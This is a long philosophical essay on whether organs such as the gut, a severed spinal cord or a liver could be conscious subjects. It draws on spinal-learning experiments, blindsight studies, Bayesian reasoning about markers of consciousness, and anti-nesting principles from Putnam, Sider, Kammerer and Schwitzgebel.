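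Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin often cause nausea when swallowed, but Hasler reports that the nausea largely disappears when people receive the drug intravenously. Hasler finds this hard to explain if the gut is a "mere conduit", but a conduit would explain it quite well. The swallowed drug activates serotonin receptors in the gut, nerves carry the signal to the brainstem, and the person feels sick. An injection into a vein largely avoids that route. The comparison also isn't a clean test, because a swallowed dose acts more slowly and for longer. Hasler accepts that the contributory thesis is the more natural explanation.

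GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a hormone that the gut releases after meals, reduce appetite and may also affect mood, anxiety and compulsive behaviour. Hasler attributes this partly to signals through the vagus and concludes that the gut sends the brain information about more than how much someone has eaten. However, liraglutide, one of these drugs, can also reach receptors in the brain from the blood, at least in rodents, so not all of its effects are evidence of what the gut sends. Even the effects that begin in the gut are changes in the person's appetite and mood.

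### Five tests

Hasler proposes five ways to distinguish the theses and says that none would be decisive alone.

| Test | What researchers would measure | Contributory thesis predicts | Partial-subject thesis predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information that stays in the gut | Which nutrients, bile acids, bacterial products and tensions the gut distinguishes, and how many of these distinctions reach the brain | What stays in the gut serves only local regulation | The gut organises and evaluates some of what never reaches the brain |
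| Disconnection | Whether sensitization, conditioning and other markers survive without the brain | The markers collapse | The markers largely survive |
| Conflict | Whether the gut's reactions form a consistent evaluation that stays separate from the person's | The person weighs the gut's signals against other desires | The gut's evaluation is unified but never combines with the person's |
| Integration | Activity in the gut and brain at the same time | The two form one maximally integrated system | The gut is a maximum by itself |
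| Drugs confined to the gut | Markers in the gut when the drug level varies there but not in the brain | The markers follow total exposure | The markers follow exposure in the gut |

The first test would probably reveal plenty of information that never reaches the brain, since Hasler reports that most of the gut's sensory signals end locally. The contributory thesis doesn't have to account for this information, although Hasler says the thesis leaves it "unaccounted for". The kidney also responds to differences that never reach the brain, and people don't usually infer a second subject from that. Hasler concedes that such information need not be part of anyone's experience. It would be more interesting if the gut used such information flexibly, for example by learning to treat a harmless bacterial product as a warning.

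Disconnecting the gut from the brain is the most useful test because researchers can already study isolated loops of intestine, a colon kept alive outside the body, and patients after spinal injury or surgery on the vagus nerve. Some sensitization clearly survives, but a single sea slug neuron can show that too. It would count for more if conditioning survived. If every marker disappeared, and the operation had not damaged the gut, that would be strong evidence that the gut's apparent sophistication depends on the brain. The partial-subject thesis also implies, uncomfortably, that a complete gut kept alive on a laboratory bench might still have experiences.

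A person's gut often conflicts with what they want, but their desires also often conflict with each other. Hasler mentions people who want a food that their gut rejects, and people who can't overcome an aversion they know to be irrational. The second example is weak because the insular cortex, which is part of the brain, is involved when rats learn to avoid a taste that preceded illness. Knowing that something is irrational also often fails to change a perception. Two lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal, and nobody concludes from this that a second mind is looking at them. Hasler's criterion is stricter and better, since it requires the gut to weigh its own signals against one another while remaining closed to the person's evaluation. Hasler bases this test on research on split-brain patients, whose cases remain disputed.

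Integration in the gut is difficult to measure, partly because the gut moves and electrodes tend to break off. Schemann's group instead applied dyes that change colour with a neuron's voltage and filmed the result. Comparing the gut with the brain would require recording from both at once. Researchers also disagree about how well the available measures approximate Φ.

Drugs that stay in the gut are the least informative of the five. Loperamide, a common medicine for diarrhoea, slows the intestine but barely enters the brain. Its effect follows the dose in the gut, as the partial-subject thesis predicts, but so would its effect on an organ that has receptors for the drug and feels nothing. The contributory thesis doesn't really predict otherwise, since it allows the gut to process signals locally before they reach the brain.

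### The evolutionary objection

Several accounts of how experience evolved place its origin in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. They include those of Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, and Godfrey-Smith. Their criteria differ, but they connect experience with animals that moved quickly towards or away from things, sensed them at a distance and had centralised brains. A hunting animal has to combine several senses, keep track of its prey and choose between actions. The gut mainly senses what touches it, and many of its activities take minutes or hours. Hasler regards this difference as the strongest evolutionary objection to the partial-subject thesis.

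Hasler replies that the gut has independently kept many of the properties that might explain experience in Cambrian animals, such as integration, associative learning and valenced states. But associative learning in a disconnected gut is still unproven, and if "valenced" means that a state feels good or bad, the argument is circular. Simple conditioning also falls well short of Ginsburg and Jablonka's criterion, which requires an animal to learn about new combinations of stimuli and build one association on another.

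The age of the gut's nervous system doesn't answer the objection either. Annahazi and Schemann infer from *Hydra* that nervous systems like the gut's came before brains, and Hasler suggests that the brain's consciousness was built on this older system. However, *Minding the gut* cites an argument that the enteric and central nervous systems originated independently. In human embryos, enteric neurons develop mostly from the neural crest, cells that migrate from the edge of the future brain and spinal cord, and invertebrates have no true neural crest. So the human gut did not simply inherit *Hydra*'s network. Even inheriting it might not have given the gut experience, since Hasler notes that Godfrey-Smith places most of *Hydra*'s relatives at or below the threshold of experience.

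Someone who thinks the gut could be conscious could reply that these accounts explain why experience evolved, not everywhere it can occur. A completely paralysed person is still conscious, which is a good reason to think movement itself isn't necessary. But that person still has a brain that evolved to guide a moving animal, and the gut has no such brain. If experience arose separately in the gut, it presumably had some other use there or was a by-product of the gut's organisation. Hasler doesn't identify anything in digestion that would need experience.

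## Learning and purposive action without reported experience

One way to test the gut for a mind is to disconnect it from the brain and see which abilities survive. Physiologists have done this to the spinal cord since at least the eighteenth century. A severed cord can still aim a foot at an irritant, switch feet when the first one is missing, and learn from the consequences of a movement. Yet people with severe cord injuries say they don't feel the stimuli that trigger their reflexes. Either learning and purposive action are weaker signs of experience than they seem, or the cord has experiences that the injured person doesn't know about.

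### The decapitated frog

In 1853, the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger described an experiment that later became a standard laboratory exercise. Klein (2016) gives the usual steps in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain, hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with one foot. The experimenter washes the frog, waits five minutes, amputates the foot it used and applies the acid again. The frog typically uses the other foot, or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

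Pflüger took the choice of a new means to the same end as a sign of consciousness, and concluded that the spinal cord is conscious. He accepted the odd consequence that a kitten with a divided cord "has two souls", a claim the biologist T. H. Huxley quotes in *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870). According to Pflüger, the front soul cries, bites and scratches, and the back soul feels and wills just as much.

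The philosopher Rudolf Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements while it still had a brain and was merely repeating them. But a headless frog can also cope with postures it has probably never been in. If an experimenter holds one leg at a right angle to the body and irritates it, the other leg rises to the same position and wipes it. So Lotze was probably wrong about stored movements, but the spinal cord may have a more general ability to keep track of where the limbs are and direct a foot to the irritated spot, which would let it handle a new posture without practice. In 1980, O. I. Fukson, Mikhail Berkinblit and Anatol Feldman found that frogs with only a spinal cord adjust their wiping to the position of the irritated limb.

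Some of the most impressive feats need more than a spinal cord. Friedrich Goltz reported in 1869 that a frog rising under an inverted jar would swim back down, out from under the rim and up to the surface. Klein calls this astonishing for an animal without a brain. But according to James, in *The Principles of Psychology*, a frog with only a spinal cord can't turn over when laid on its back, and swimming returns only if the medulla and cerebellum remain. The frog in the jar must therefore have kept part of its brain. William Rutherford reported in 1871 that frogs can still change feet after a cut below the medulla. James adds that the stump first makes useless movements, and that many frogs then pause before using the other foot.

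Goltz resisted Pflüger's conclusion. According to Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography*, he found no memory or intelligence in the brainless frog. In his most famous experiment, he slowly heated frogs in water. An intact frog became restless at about 25°C and struggled to get out, while a frog without a brain sat still until the heat killed it. This suggests that the wiping doesn't come from a general tendency to avoid harm. Pflüger could still have answered that the spinal cord feels acid but not slow heat.

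Pflüger's main British ally, George Henry Lewes, argued that the experiments forced one either to credit decapitated animals with sensation or to stop crediting intact ones. He expected decapitated animals to show whatever behaviour someone chose as the mark of sensation and will. In one experiment, he cut a frog's spinal cord halfway down the back. When he irritated the front half, the frog crawled on its front legs and dragged the hind ones. When he irritated the back half, the hind legs tried to crawl and the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that if lying still proved that the hind legs had lost their will, it proved the same of the front legs, which were still connected to the brain.

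Levin argues about organs in the same way, but his case is harder to make than Pflüger's case for the spinal cord. The spinal cord consists of neurons, develops from the same embryonic tube as the brain, and does things that look much more like choosing than anything a liver does. Anyone who finds Pflüger unconvincing therefore has even less reason to credit a liver with experience. Lewes's dilemma applies only to people who infer consciousness from behaviour alone. Someone who believes that an intact frog is conscious because of both its behaviour and its brain can consistently doubt that a headless frog is.

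James thought that the dispute could go on forever, because arguments from continuity can "level up or level down". One side assumed that the spinal cord was unconscious and inferred that the brain's intelligence might not depend on consciousness either, while the other assumed that it did and inferred a fainter consciousness in the cord. Klein agrees that no experiment could have settled the question, and argues that the mechanists won because their research programme was more productive. By 1911, the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon was telling students in a textbook, with almost no argument, that purposive movements need not be intended.

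This history partly supports Rouleau and Levin's complaint that scientists follow convention in deciding where to look for minds. But evidence can still help. Unlike frogs, people can say what they feel, so researchers can at least find out how often a supposed mark of consciousness occurs in people who report no experience.

### Learning in a severed spinal cord

Pflüger's frogs adjusted their movements but didn't clearly learn anything. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews fifty years of evidence that the spinal cord can learn. In the main experiment it covers on learning from consequences, researchers cut a rat's cord in the upper back to disconnect its hind legs from its brain. In the apparatus described in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, the rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging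 down and a wire taped to one paw. When the leg drops, the wire touches salt water and completes a circuit, and a shock to a leg muscle makes the leg bend. A second, "yoked" rat gets the same shocks at the same moments, wherever its own leg is.

The first rat holds its leg up for longer and longer, which reduces the shocks, while the yoked rat does not. In *Sparing of Descending Axons Rescues Interneuron Plasticity in the Lumbar Cord*, which used eight rats in each group, the rats that controlled the shock held the leg up for 37 seconds on average. The difference persists when researchers later test both groups under the same conditions. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* reports that the yoked rats also fail to learn when they get control of the shock. They fail even if the researchers switch to the other leg, so a tired muscle couldn't explain it.

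The spinal cord passes this test, which is essentially the experiment that nobody has yet tried on slices of liver. Grau and colleagues report that the start of the shock, not its end, strengthens the response. This fits badly with the idea that the cord learns to escape pain, because the end of the shock should then matter. They suggest instead that the cord detects a regularity, because for the first rat the shock always arrives with the leg in the same position.

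*Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation* (Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues, 2024), from Aya Takeoka's group, identified some of the neurons responsible. Mice with no input from the brain learned to keep a hind leg up within ten minutes, but their yoked partners did not. When the researchers swapped the two roles the next day, the trained mice still kept their legs up, so the earlier training interfered with the new arrangement. RIKEN's *brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* explains the results for general readers.

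The team then disabled different sets of spinal neurons. Without certain neurons towards the back of the cord, which express the gene *Ptf1a*, the mice didn't learn. Silencing these neurons after training didn't affect the memory. Silencing another set, which express *En1* and lie nearer the belly, made the cord behave on the second day as if it had never been trained. Exciting the *En1* neurons made recall 80% faster. Learning and recall in the cord therefore depend on different cells.

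The experiment shows that the cord associates a shock with the position of the leg. RIKEN calls the shock an "unpleasant feeling", but the experiment doesn't show whether anything feels it. Pflüger and Lotze were arguing about that question, and knowing which neurons are involved doesn't answer it. The learning also doesn't require a painful stimulus. In a 2025 preprint, *Spinal dI3 neurons are involved in sustained motor adaptation*, mice with severed cords learned to hold a leg higher when the height of the toe controlled stimulation of nerve fibres for light touch.

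The cord also shows Pavlovian learning. Richard Thompson and his students paired weak stimulation of one leg nerve with strong stimulation of another. Afterward, the weak stimulus made the leg bend more than it did in animals that had received the two stimuli separately. In later studies, learning occurred only if the weak stimulus came first, and it faded when the weak stimulus was repeated alone. Grau's group found two effects that psychologists usually explain by attention. Rats with severed cords learned less about a stimulus if they had already received it alone or if it came with a more noticeable one.

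Critics reply that this isn't true associative learning, because training only strengthens a slight response that the weak stimulus already produced. Grau and colleagues answer that the same is true of standard examples. Animals learn to blink at a tone that is followed by a puff of air, but researchers now think this depends on a connection that existed in the cerebellum before training. The answer seems right, so a defender of organ minds can't dismiss the cord as a poor example of learning. By the standards that psychologists apply to rats, the evidence for learning is much better in the severed cord than in any organ outside the nervous system.

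### What people feel below a spinal injury

Huxley's *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874) takes its main evidence against a conscious spinal cord from people with spinal injuries. A man whose cord has been divided in the middle of the back by an accident feels no touch or pain when his feet are cut or burned, but his legs draw up vigorously when his soles are tickled. *The Doctrine of the Reflex-Function*, a nineteenth-century review, reports the same of many carefully examined patients. *Reflex Conditions in Gross Injuries of the Spinal Cord* describes a "mass-reflex" in which scratching the sole can bend the leg, empty the bladder and cause heavy sweating.

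Three details complicate this evidence:

- The reflex isn't quite the one the person had before. In uninjured people, a painful stimulus to the skin makes the leg start to bend after about 50 to 70 milliseconds. According to *Recovery of neuronal and network excitability after spinal cord injury*, that response disappears in people who have lost all voluntary movement below the injury, and a slower one, after more than 100 milliseconds, replaces it.
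- Doctors call an injury "complete" if the patient has no feeling or movement below it, so it is true by definition that these patients feel nothing there when doctors test them. *Targeting Sensory and Motor Integration for Recovery of Movement After CNS Injury* points out that most patients, even those with no function left below the injury, still have some intact fibres crossing it.
- Many patients have chronic pain that seems to come from below the injury, although they can't feel a touch there. Grau and colleagues suggest that some of this pain comes from sensory neurons whose fibres run into the injured part of the cord. Signals from the damaged tissue there can make these neurons fire without any stimulus to the body. So a leg can withdraw without the person feeling pain, and the person can feel pain in a leg that nothing is touching.

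The reports still show that the injured man's leg withdraws from a burn although he feels no pain, so *his* pain isn't necessary for the movement. In an uninjured person, the pain might seem to explain the withdrawal because a burnt foot causes both. The physician William Alison accepted the facts but warned against inferring too much from them. He thought nerves might produce the movement without sensation after an injury even though sensation normally accompanies it.

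Huxley went further and argued that a frog's cord is probably unconscious because a man's is. But the man can report only what he himself feels. In 1875, a writer in The Spectator considered whether the accident had divided the man into two bodies, both able to suffer, with the lower one no longer able to think or speak. The writer called this hypothesis startling and noted that physiologists didn't hold it. Huxley admitted that logic could not refute it, but appealed to a legal maxim that treats what does not appear as if it did not exist. A conscious cord with no means of communicating wouldn't appear either, so the maxim, though reasonable in court, isn't evidence against one.

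Huxley also pointed out that brain injuries abolish consciousness while cord injuries leave it intact. Lewes replied that destroying the medulla stops breathing, but the medulla isn't the only organ of breathing, since the lungs are needed as well. And if the cord had a separate consciousness, it might continue when the brain's stopped. The human evidence doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't require a second consciousness either. Huxley had conceded four years earlier that the question of the frog's consciousness was "totally insoluble".

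### Seeing and learning without reported awareness

Similar cases occur within the brain. In the early 1970s, a patient known as D.B. had surgery that removed part of his visual cortex and left him blind in much of the left half of his visual field. Lawrence Weiskrantz, Elizabeth Warrington and colleagues (1974) asked him to point to lights there and to guess whether lines were vertical or horizontal. He was right far more often than chance would predict, although he said he saw nothing and thought he was guessing. Weiskrantz called this ability *blindsight*.

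Researchers dispute whether blindsight is unconscious. D.B. sometimes had a vague feeling that something was there, and Ian Phillips (2021) argues that such patients have faint conscious vision that they are reluctant to call seeing. A cautious person may say "no" when asked whether they saw a dim flash, but caution can't affect a forced choice between left and right. When Morten Overgaard and colleagues (2008) let a patient rate the clarity of each experience on a scale instead of answering yes or no, accuracy rose with the ratings. If Phillips is right, yes-or-no reports can easily miss an experience, which gives Levin's view some support.

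Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig (1995) tested whether monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side would report lights in the affected half of their visual field. The monkeys could reach accurately for these lights, but when they could also press a panel that meant "no light", they pressed it. The experiment works because the monkeys see normally in the other half of the visual field and can learn there what the panel means. An isolated spinal cord or a liver has no such normal case to compare its responses with.

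Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) compared two versions of eyeblink conditioning. In *delay* conditioning, a sound continues until a puff of air hits the eye. In *trace* conditioning, the sound stops half a second or a second before the puff. Volunteers watched a silent film during training and afterwards answered questions about how the sounds and puffs were related. They learned the delay version whether or not they had noticed the relation, but only those who had noticed it learned the trace version. Patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus could learn only the delay version.

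If this is right, trace conditioning is a better marker of consciousness than delay conditioning. But Peter Lovibond and David Shanks (2002) doubted whether such questionnaires detect everything that people were aware of during training. Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009) found trace conditioning in some patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, but not in volunteers under anaesthesia. This could mean that the patients were more conscious than their doctors thought, or that trace conditioning doesn't require awareness.

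The evidence on reward is equally contested. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) showed people symbols so briefly, with other images before and after, that they couldn't tell the symbols apart. Pressing a button won money after some symbols and lost money after others. People's choices still improved. But Lina Skora and colleagues (2021) checked awareness more strictly in a similar task and found learning only from symbols people consciously saw.

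Skora's result appears to conflict with the experiments on severed spinal cords, which learn from consequences without a brain. Grau and colleagues argue that different mechanisms can learn the same relation, which suggests a way to reconcile the findings. The cord adjusts a reflex it already has and learns only about the position of its own limb, whereas a person in Skora's task has to connect an arbitrary symbol with an arbitrary action. Perhaps only the second kind of learning needs awareness. If so, we could infer little about consciousness from a report that an organ "learns from reward" without knowing which kind of learning it was.

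The cerebellum raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. It normally contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons and plays a central part in delay eyeblink conditioning, yet people born without one are conscious. In 2014, doctors in China reported that a 24-year-old woman who had come to hospital with dizziness and nausea had no cerebellum. She had walked and talked late and was still unsteady on her feet, but she could describe her symptoms. Her case doesn't show whether an intact cerebellum has experiences of its own.

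### The reply from privacy

When people say they would know if their liver were conscious, Levin replies, "you don't feel me being conscious either". Rouleau and Levin make the same point about tissues in general. They think we should be no more surprised to be unaware of a tissue's inner perspective than to be unaware of other people's experiences, or of what the brain's non-verbal hemisphere experiences. The last comparison is less secure, since researchers disagree about split-brain patients.

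The reply answers that objection, and it also applies to the injured man, the patient with blindsight and the woman with no cerebellum. Their reports show that the speaker lacks a certain experience, but they don't rule out that some part of the body has it.

However, the reply gives no positive support for the idea that organs are conscious. A person wouldn't feel their liver being conscious whether or not it was conscious in the way Levin proposes, so the absence of that feeling favours neither hypothesis.

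The reply also leaves out a difference between Levin and a liver. I can't feel Levin's experience, but he can tell me about it, he has a brain like mine, and he uses words such as "pain" much as I do. Levin acknowledges that a liver can't speak for itself and says his group is working on interfaces for communicating with unfamiliar kinds of intelligence. Such an interface could be very useful in medicine. But a car already turns the condition of its engine into the words "check engine", and its engineers chose those words. To count as testimony, a liver's messages would have to contain something about experience that the interface's designers hadn't put there.

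### How much a marker can show

A marker can be good evidence even if it sometimes occurs without consciousness. How good it is depends on how often that happens, and Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let C mean that a system is conscious and M that it has the marker. Then

P(C | M) = P(M | C) · P(C) / [P(M | C) · P(C) + P(M | not C) · P(not C)].

The following figures are invented. Suppose that before looking for the marker we give a certain kind of system a 1% chance of being conscious. Suppose also that 90% of conscious systems have the marker, and 60% of non-conscious ones do. Then

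P(C | M) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.603 ≈ 1.5%.

Among 10,000 such systems, 100 would be conscious, and 90 of those would have the marker. Of the 9,900 that are not conscious, 5,940 would also have it. Only 90 of the 6,030 systems with the marker would therefore be conscious, so finding the marker raises the probability of consciousness from 1% to about 1.5%.

The next table keeps the 90% and changes the other two figures, which are also invented.

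| Share of non-conscious systems with the marker | Result if we start at 1% | Result if we start at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 60% |
| 5% | 15% | 95% |
| 1% | 48% | 99% |

If a marker often occurs without consciousness, observing it leaves people close to their initial estimates of whether something is conscious. This is a numerical version of James's stalemate, in which Pflüger and Huxley could agree on what the frog did and still disagree about what it felt. Initial estimates would matter less with a marker that hardly ever occurs without consciousness, so finding one is the most useful thing a defender of organ minds could do.

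Rouleau and Levin ask for equal standards, which is fair as a rule for interpreting the marker. But they also recommend ignoring composition and origin, which amounts to giving a liver and a human being the same starting probability of being conscious, even though other people resemble us far more closely than a liver does.

The hard part is estimating how often the marker occurs without consciousness, because researchers would need a set of systems that they *knew* to be non-conscious. The severed spinal cord would be especially useful to include because it learns so well, but according to the reply from privacy, we don't know whether it is conscious. Someone who counts the cord as non-conscious will conclude that learning is a poor marker, while someone like Pflüger will leave it out and conclude that learning is a good one, so both partly assume the answer.

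Studies of people avoid some of this circularity. Clark and Squire could estimate how often people learn an association without noticing it, but everyone in their experiment was conscious, so the result can't be used to estimate how often non-conscious systems learn one. The estimate also depends on how broadly one describes the marker. "Learns from experience" covers gene network models and perhaps some metals, while "learns about a signal that ended a second before the outcome" covers far fewer things.

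Combining several markers can help. Each marker multiplies the starting odds by its strength, which is its rate among conscious systems divided by its rate among non-conscious ones. In the invented example, the strength is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Five independent markers of this strength would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise the probability from 1% to about 7%. If the five always occurred together, they would count as one marker, and the probability would still be 1.5%.

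Markers of consciousness in the same tissue are often far from independent. In the spinal cord, both associative learning and learning from consequences depend on NMDA receptors, which help strengthen connections between neurons. One basic form of plasticity may explain every kind of learning found there, so counting each as independent evidence would overstate the case for consciousness.

Birch's approach tries to avoid this by using markers of different kinds. In 2021, he and his colleagues assessed octopuses, crabs and related animals for the British government with eight criteria:

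1. The animal has sensors for damage.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different sources.
3. Its damage sensors are connected to those regions.
4. Painkillers or anaesthetics change its responses to injury.
5. It trades off avoiding harm against gaining a reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
7. It learns by association or from consequences. Habituation and sensitization don't count.
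8. It values painkillers more when it is injured.

Birch and his colleagues designed the list for whole animals, but it can also be applied to a severed spinal cord. The cord receives signals from damage sensors, morphine weakens its reflexes, and it learns in the way the list requires. The frog's well-aimed wiping arguably counts as flexible protection. So the cord meets three or four of the criteria, and a liver meets at most one or two. Levin could fairly object that the second and third criteria exclude everything without a brain from the start. The criteria about trade-offs and demand for painkillers don't, but there is no good evidence that a severed cord or a liver meets either of them.

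In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch uses evidence of this kind mainly to decide when to take precautions. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if the evidence is good enough to work out what might harm the system. This standard is lower than probable consciousness but higher than bare possibility, which the reply from privacy leaves open even for a kneecap.

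Birch has also proposed identifying abilities that conscious perception makes easier in humans and checking whether they occur together in other animals. The same approach suggests better experiments on the cord and the gut. Researchers could insert a silent gap between the two stimuli in Thompson's procedure, or test a rat's cord in a setup where it can avoid a shock to one leg or a stronger shock to the other, but not both. If the cord failed both tests while still passing the simpler ones, that would be a reason to think its learning is of a kind that people manage without noticing. If it passed, Pflüger's conclusion would be worth reconsidering.

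## Whether a part of a conscious being can be a separate subject

Pflüger thought that a kitten with a divided spinal cord has two souls, and Levin thinks that every healthy body holds many minds at once. Both views require that a part of a conscious being can itself be a conscious subject. Several philosophers have proposed rules against this. Most of these rules would allow a conscious liver inside a conscious person, though it is harder to show that a liver would be conscious even by itself.

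### The argument for conscious subsystems

Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine the hypothesis that a human brain contains other subjects besides the person who talks to us. The argument for it has an isolation premise and an embedding premise:

1. Isolation: some groups of neurons would be conscious if they operated alone.
2. Embedding: a group of neurons that would be conscious alone is still conscious as part of a larger conscious system.
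3. So some groups of neurons inside a conscious brain are conscious.

The argument about organs is the same, with "organs" in place of "groups of neurons". Liver transplants illustrate both premises, because some transplant teams keep the liver working for hours on a machine that pumps warm blood through it. If the liver has experiences on the machine, as the isolation premise requires, then by the embedding premise it also had them inside the donor and will have them inside the recipient, though neither person notices.

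The embedding premise has some intuitive support. Block imagined tiny conscious creatures that enter a person's brain and take over the work of a few neurons. If the person behaves exactly as before, it would be odd if she lost consciousness because some of her parts were now conscious, or if the creatures lost consciousness because they were doing the work of neurons.

Whether the isolation premise is true of brain parts depends on their size. Operations on children with epilepsy show that half a brain can support a conscious person. For much smaller groups of neurons, the main evidence is an analogy with insects. Some adult insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, and Carl Shulman argues that a human brain contains many subsystems at least as complex as an insect's whole brain. St. Jules has also argued that global workspace theory gives no principled reason why a signal must reach the entire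 brain. If so, a small group of neurons that broadcasts a signal to all its own parts might also be conscious. But the evidence for the theory comes from people's reports, and researchers can't get reports from a small group of neurons.

Organs lack even the analogy with insects, since no free-living animal resembles a liver. Annahazi and Schemann compare the gut's nervous system to *Hydra*'s, but it is doubtful whether *Hydra* feels anything. But the embedding premise is more plausible for organs than for pieces of cortex. A patch of cortex constantly exchanges signals with the rest of the brain, so cutting it out changes what it does, while a liver on a machine works much as it did in the body. Anyone who accepts that the liver would be conscious on the machine will therefore find it hard to deny that it is conscious in the body. Philosophers have mostly attacked the embedding premise,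 but the case for conscious organs depends almost entirely on the isolation premise.

### Rules against minds inside minds

An anti-nesting principle is a rule that a conscious system cannot have conscious systems as parts, or cannot itself be part of one. The best known is a condition in Putnam's account of pain that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each have the same kind of organisation as the whole. His example of what this rules out was a swarm of bees feeling pain as a single organism.

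Putnam's condition implies that if a person can feel pain, her liver can't. A person can be divided into her liver and the rest of her body, which includes the brain and so presumably has the right organisation for pain. If the liver had that organisation too, both parts would qualify, and the condition would imply that the person couldn't feel pain. A toothache would therefore be enough to prove that her liver is insentient, which seems far too easy. If physiologists found strong evidence of pain in livers, people would give up Putnam's condition rather than conclude that toothaches had been an illusion.

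Theodore Sider proposed a different rule in 2003, that only the largest candidate counts. All of a house except one window would be a house if it stood alone, but we don't count it as a second house while the window is in place, because "house" applies only to something that isn't a large part of another house. Sider thinks "conscious" works the same way. He calls anything with the internal properties of a conscious being conscious*. A brain may be conscious*, but on his view it isn't conscious, because it is a large part of a person who is also conscious*.

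The most elaborate rule is a response to Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Materialists usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behaved like us would be conscious whatever they were made of. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States, considered as a large object with people as parts, has the features that matter in these cases. It takes in information, represents itself and responds intelligently to events. Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, replies with a principle that removes a conscious state from a whole under two conditions:

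- Some part of the whole does its job only because it has conscious thoughts about the whole.
- Without any part doing such a job, the whole would no longer have the organisation that normally produces the conscious state.

Under the principle, the United States isn't conscious, because it would fall apart if Americans stopped thinking about it. But the principle does allow Schwitzgebel's imaginary "Antarean antheads" to be conscious. These creatures look like woolly mammoths and act like people, but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. Because the insects know nothing about the anthead they are part of, it can be conscious even if they are conscious too.

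The table applies each rule to a liver, along with the exclusion postulate of integrated information theory.

| Rule | What it excludes | Can a conscious person have a conscious liver? |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam's condition | A whole that divides into parts which separately qualify | No |
| Exclusion postulate | Any system that overlaps another with more Φ | Yes, if the liver doesn't overlap the conscious part of the brain |
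| Sider's rule | A large part of something else that qualifies | Not if a liver counts as a large part, though it could still be conscious* |
| Kammerer's principle | A whole that depends on its parts' conscious thoughts about it | Yes |

Kammerer's anti-nesting principle, the one most carefully designed to fit our intuitions, never rules out consciousness in a part, and a liver presumably has no thoughts about the person around it. So the principle gives no reason to deny that livers are conscious.

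### Objections to the rules

Schwitzgebel's blog post *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015) explains why materialists want a rule that minds don't nest inside one another. Most of them deny consciousness both to groups of people and to parts of people, so they need either this rule or a structural feature that only individuals have. But a rule adopted for this purpose looks ad hoc.

Kammerer tries to justify his principle by appealing to simplicity. If the thoughts of Americans already explain what the United States does, there is no need to credit the country with thoughts as well. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, answers that a person's cells arguably explain what the person does, so the same reasoning would threaten human consciousness. Explanations that refer to the group can also be simpler. An army may land on a certain beach because that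 beach offers the clearest path to the capital, and explaining the landing by every private's motives would take much longer.

Schwitzgebel also describes a case in which Kammerer's principle seems to make a group's experience stop and restart. Leo belongs to a conscious group and processes video from a deep ocean trench, which lets the group see the trench. On Monday he has never heard of the group. On Tuesday he learns about it and works as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose its sight there. His work now depends on a conscious thought about the group, so the group apparently stops seeing the trench, although it receives the same information and acts on it in the same way. On Thursday he feels better, and the group sees the trench again. Kammerer could say that Leo's thought wasn't necessary, since he did the same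 work on Monday without it. But if the standard for "necessary" is too strict, the principle may no longer rule out consciousness in the United States.

Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, objects that the exclusion postulate makes consciousness depend on a system's surroundings. If someone built an exact copy of part of a conscious brain region and connected it to simple devices that sent it the same signals, at the same moments, as the original receives from the rest of the brain, the two would be physically identical and do the same things. But the copy might be conscious while the original was not, because only the original would be part of a system with more Φ. Blackmon compares this to being the most attractive person at a party, which someone can become just because another guest goes home.

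A functionalist might accept that mental states depend partly on their surroundings. A metal disc is a coin only where people use it as money, and a state may be pain only if it has the right causes and effects in a larger system. But Blackmon's copy receives exactly the same signals as the original and differs only in how it compares with a larger system. It is hard to see why that comparison should determine whether something is in pain.

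Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, turns the puzzle into an argument that consciousness isn't physical. If physicalism is true, an exact copy of your brain minus one neuron, kept alive in a vat by a computer, would presumably be conscious. Cutter also thinks that two things with the same internal properties must be alike in whether they are conscious, so the matching part of your actual brain would be conscious too. The same reasoning applies whichever neuron is left out, so physicalism implies that there are billions of subjects where common sense says there is one.

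Sider's rule would bring the number of subjects back to one, but Cutter calls this "a wretched subterfuge". If a part of you has all the internal properties of someone in agony, it is no better off because the word "agony" doesn't apply to it. A dualist can instead suppose that the laws linking matter to experience produce only one subject for each body. This gives the right number, but mainly because dualists can choose laws that produce it.

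Cutter's argument does little to exclude conscious organs. The objects that create the problem each consist of almost the whole brain, and each would have an experience almost identical to yours. A liver's experience, if it had one, would be very different. Cutter notes that a weaker version of the common-sense premise would be enough: only one being in your chair has *rich* experience like yours. This version allows many parts to have simple experiences.

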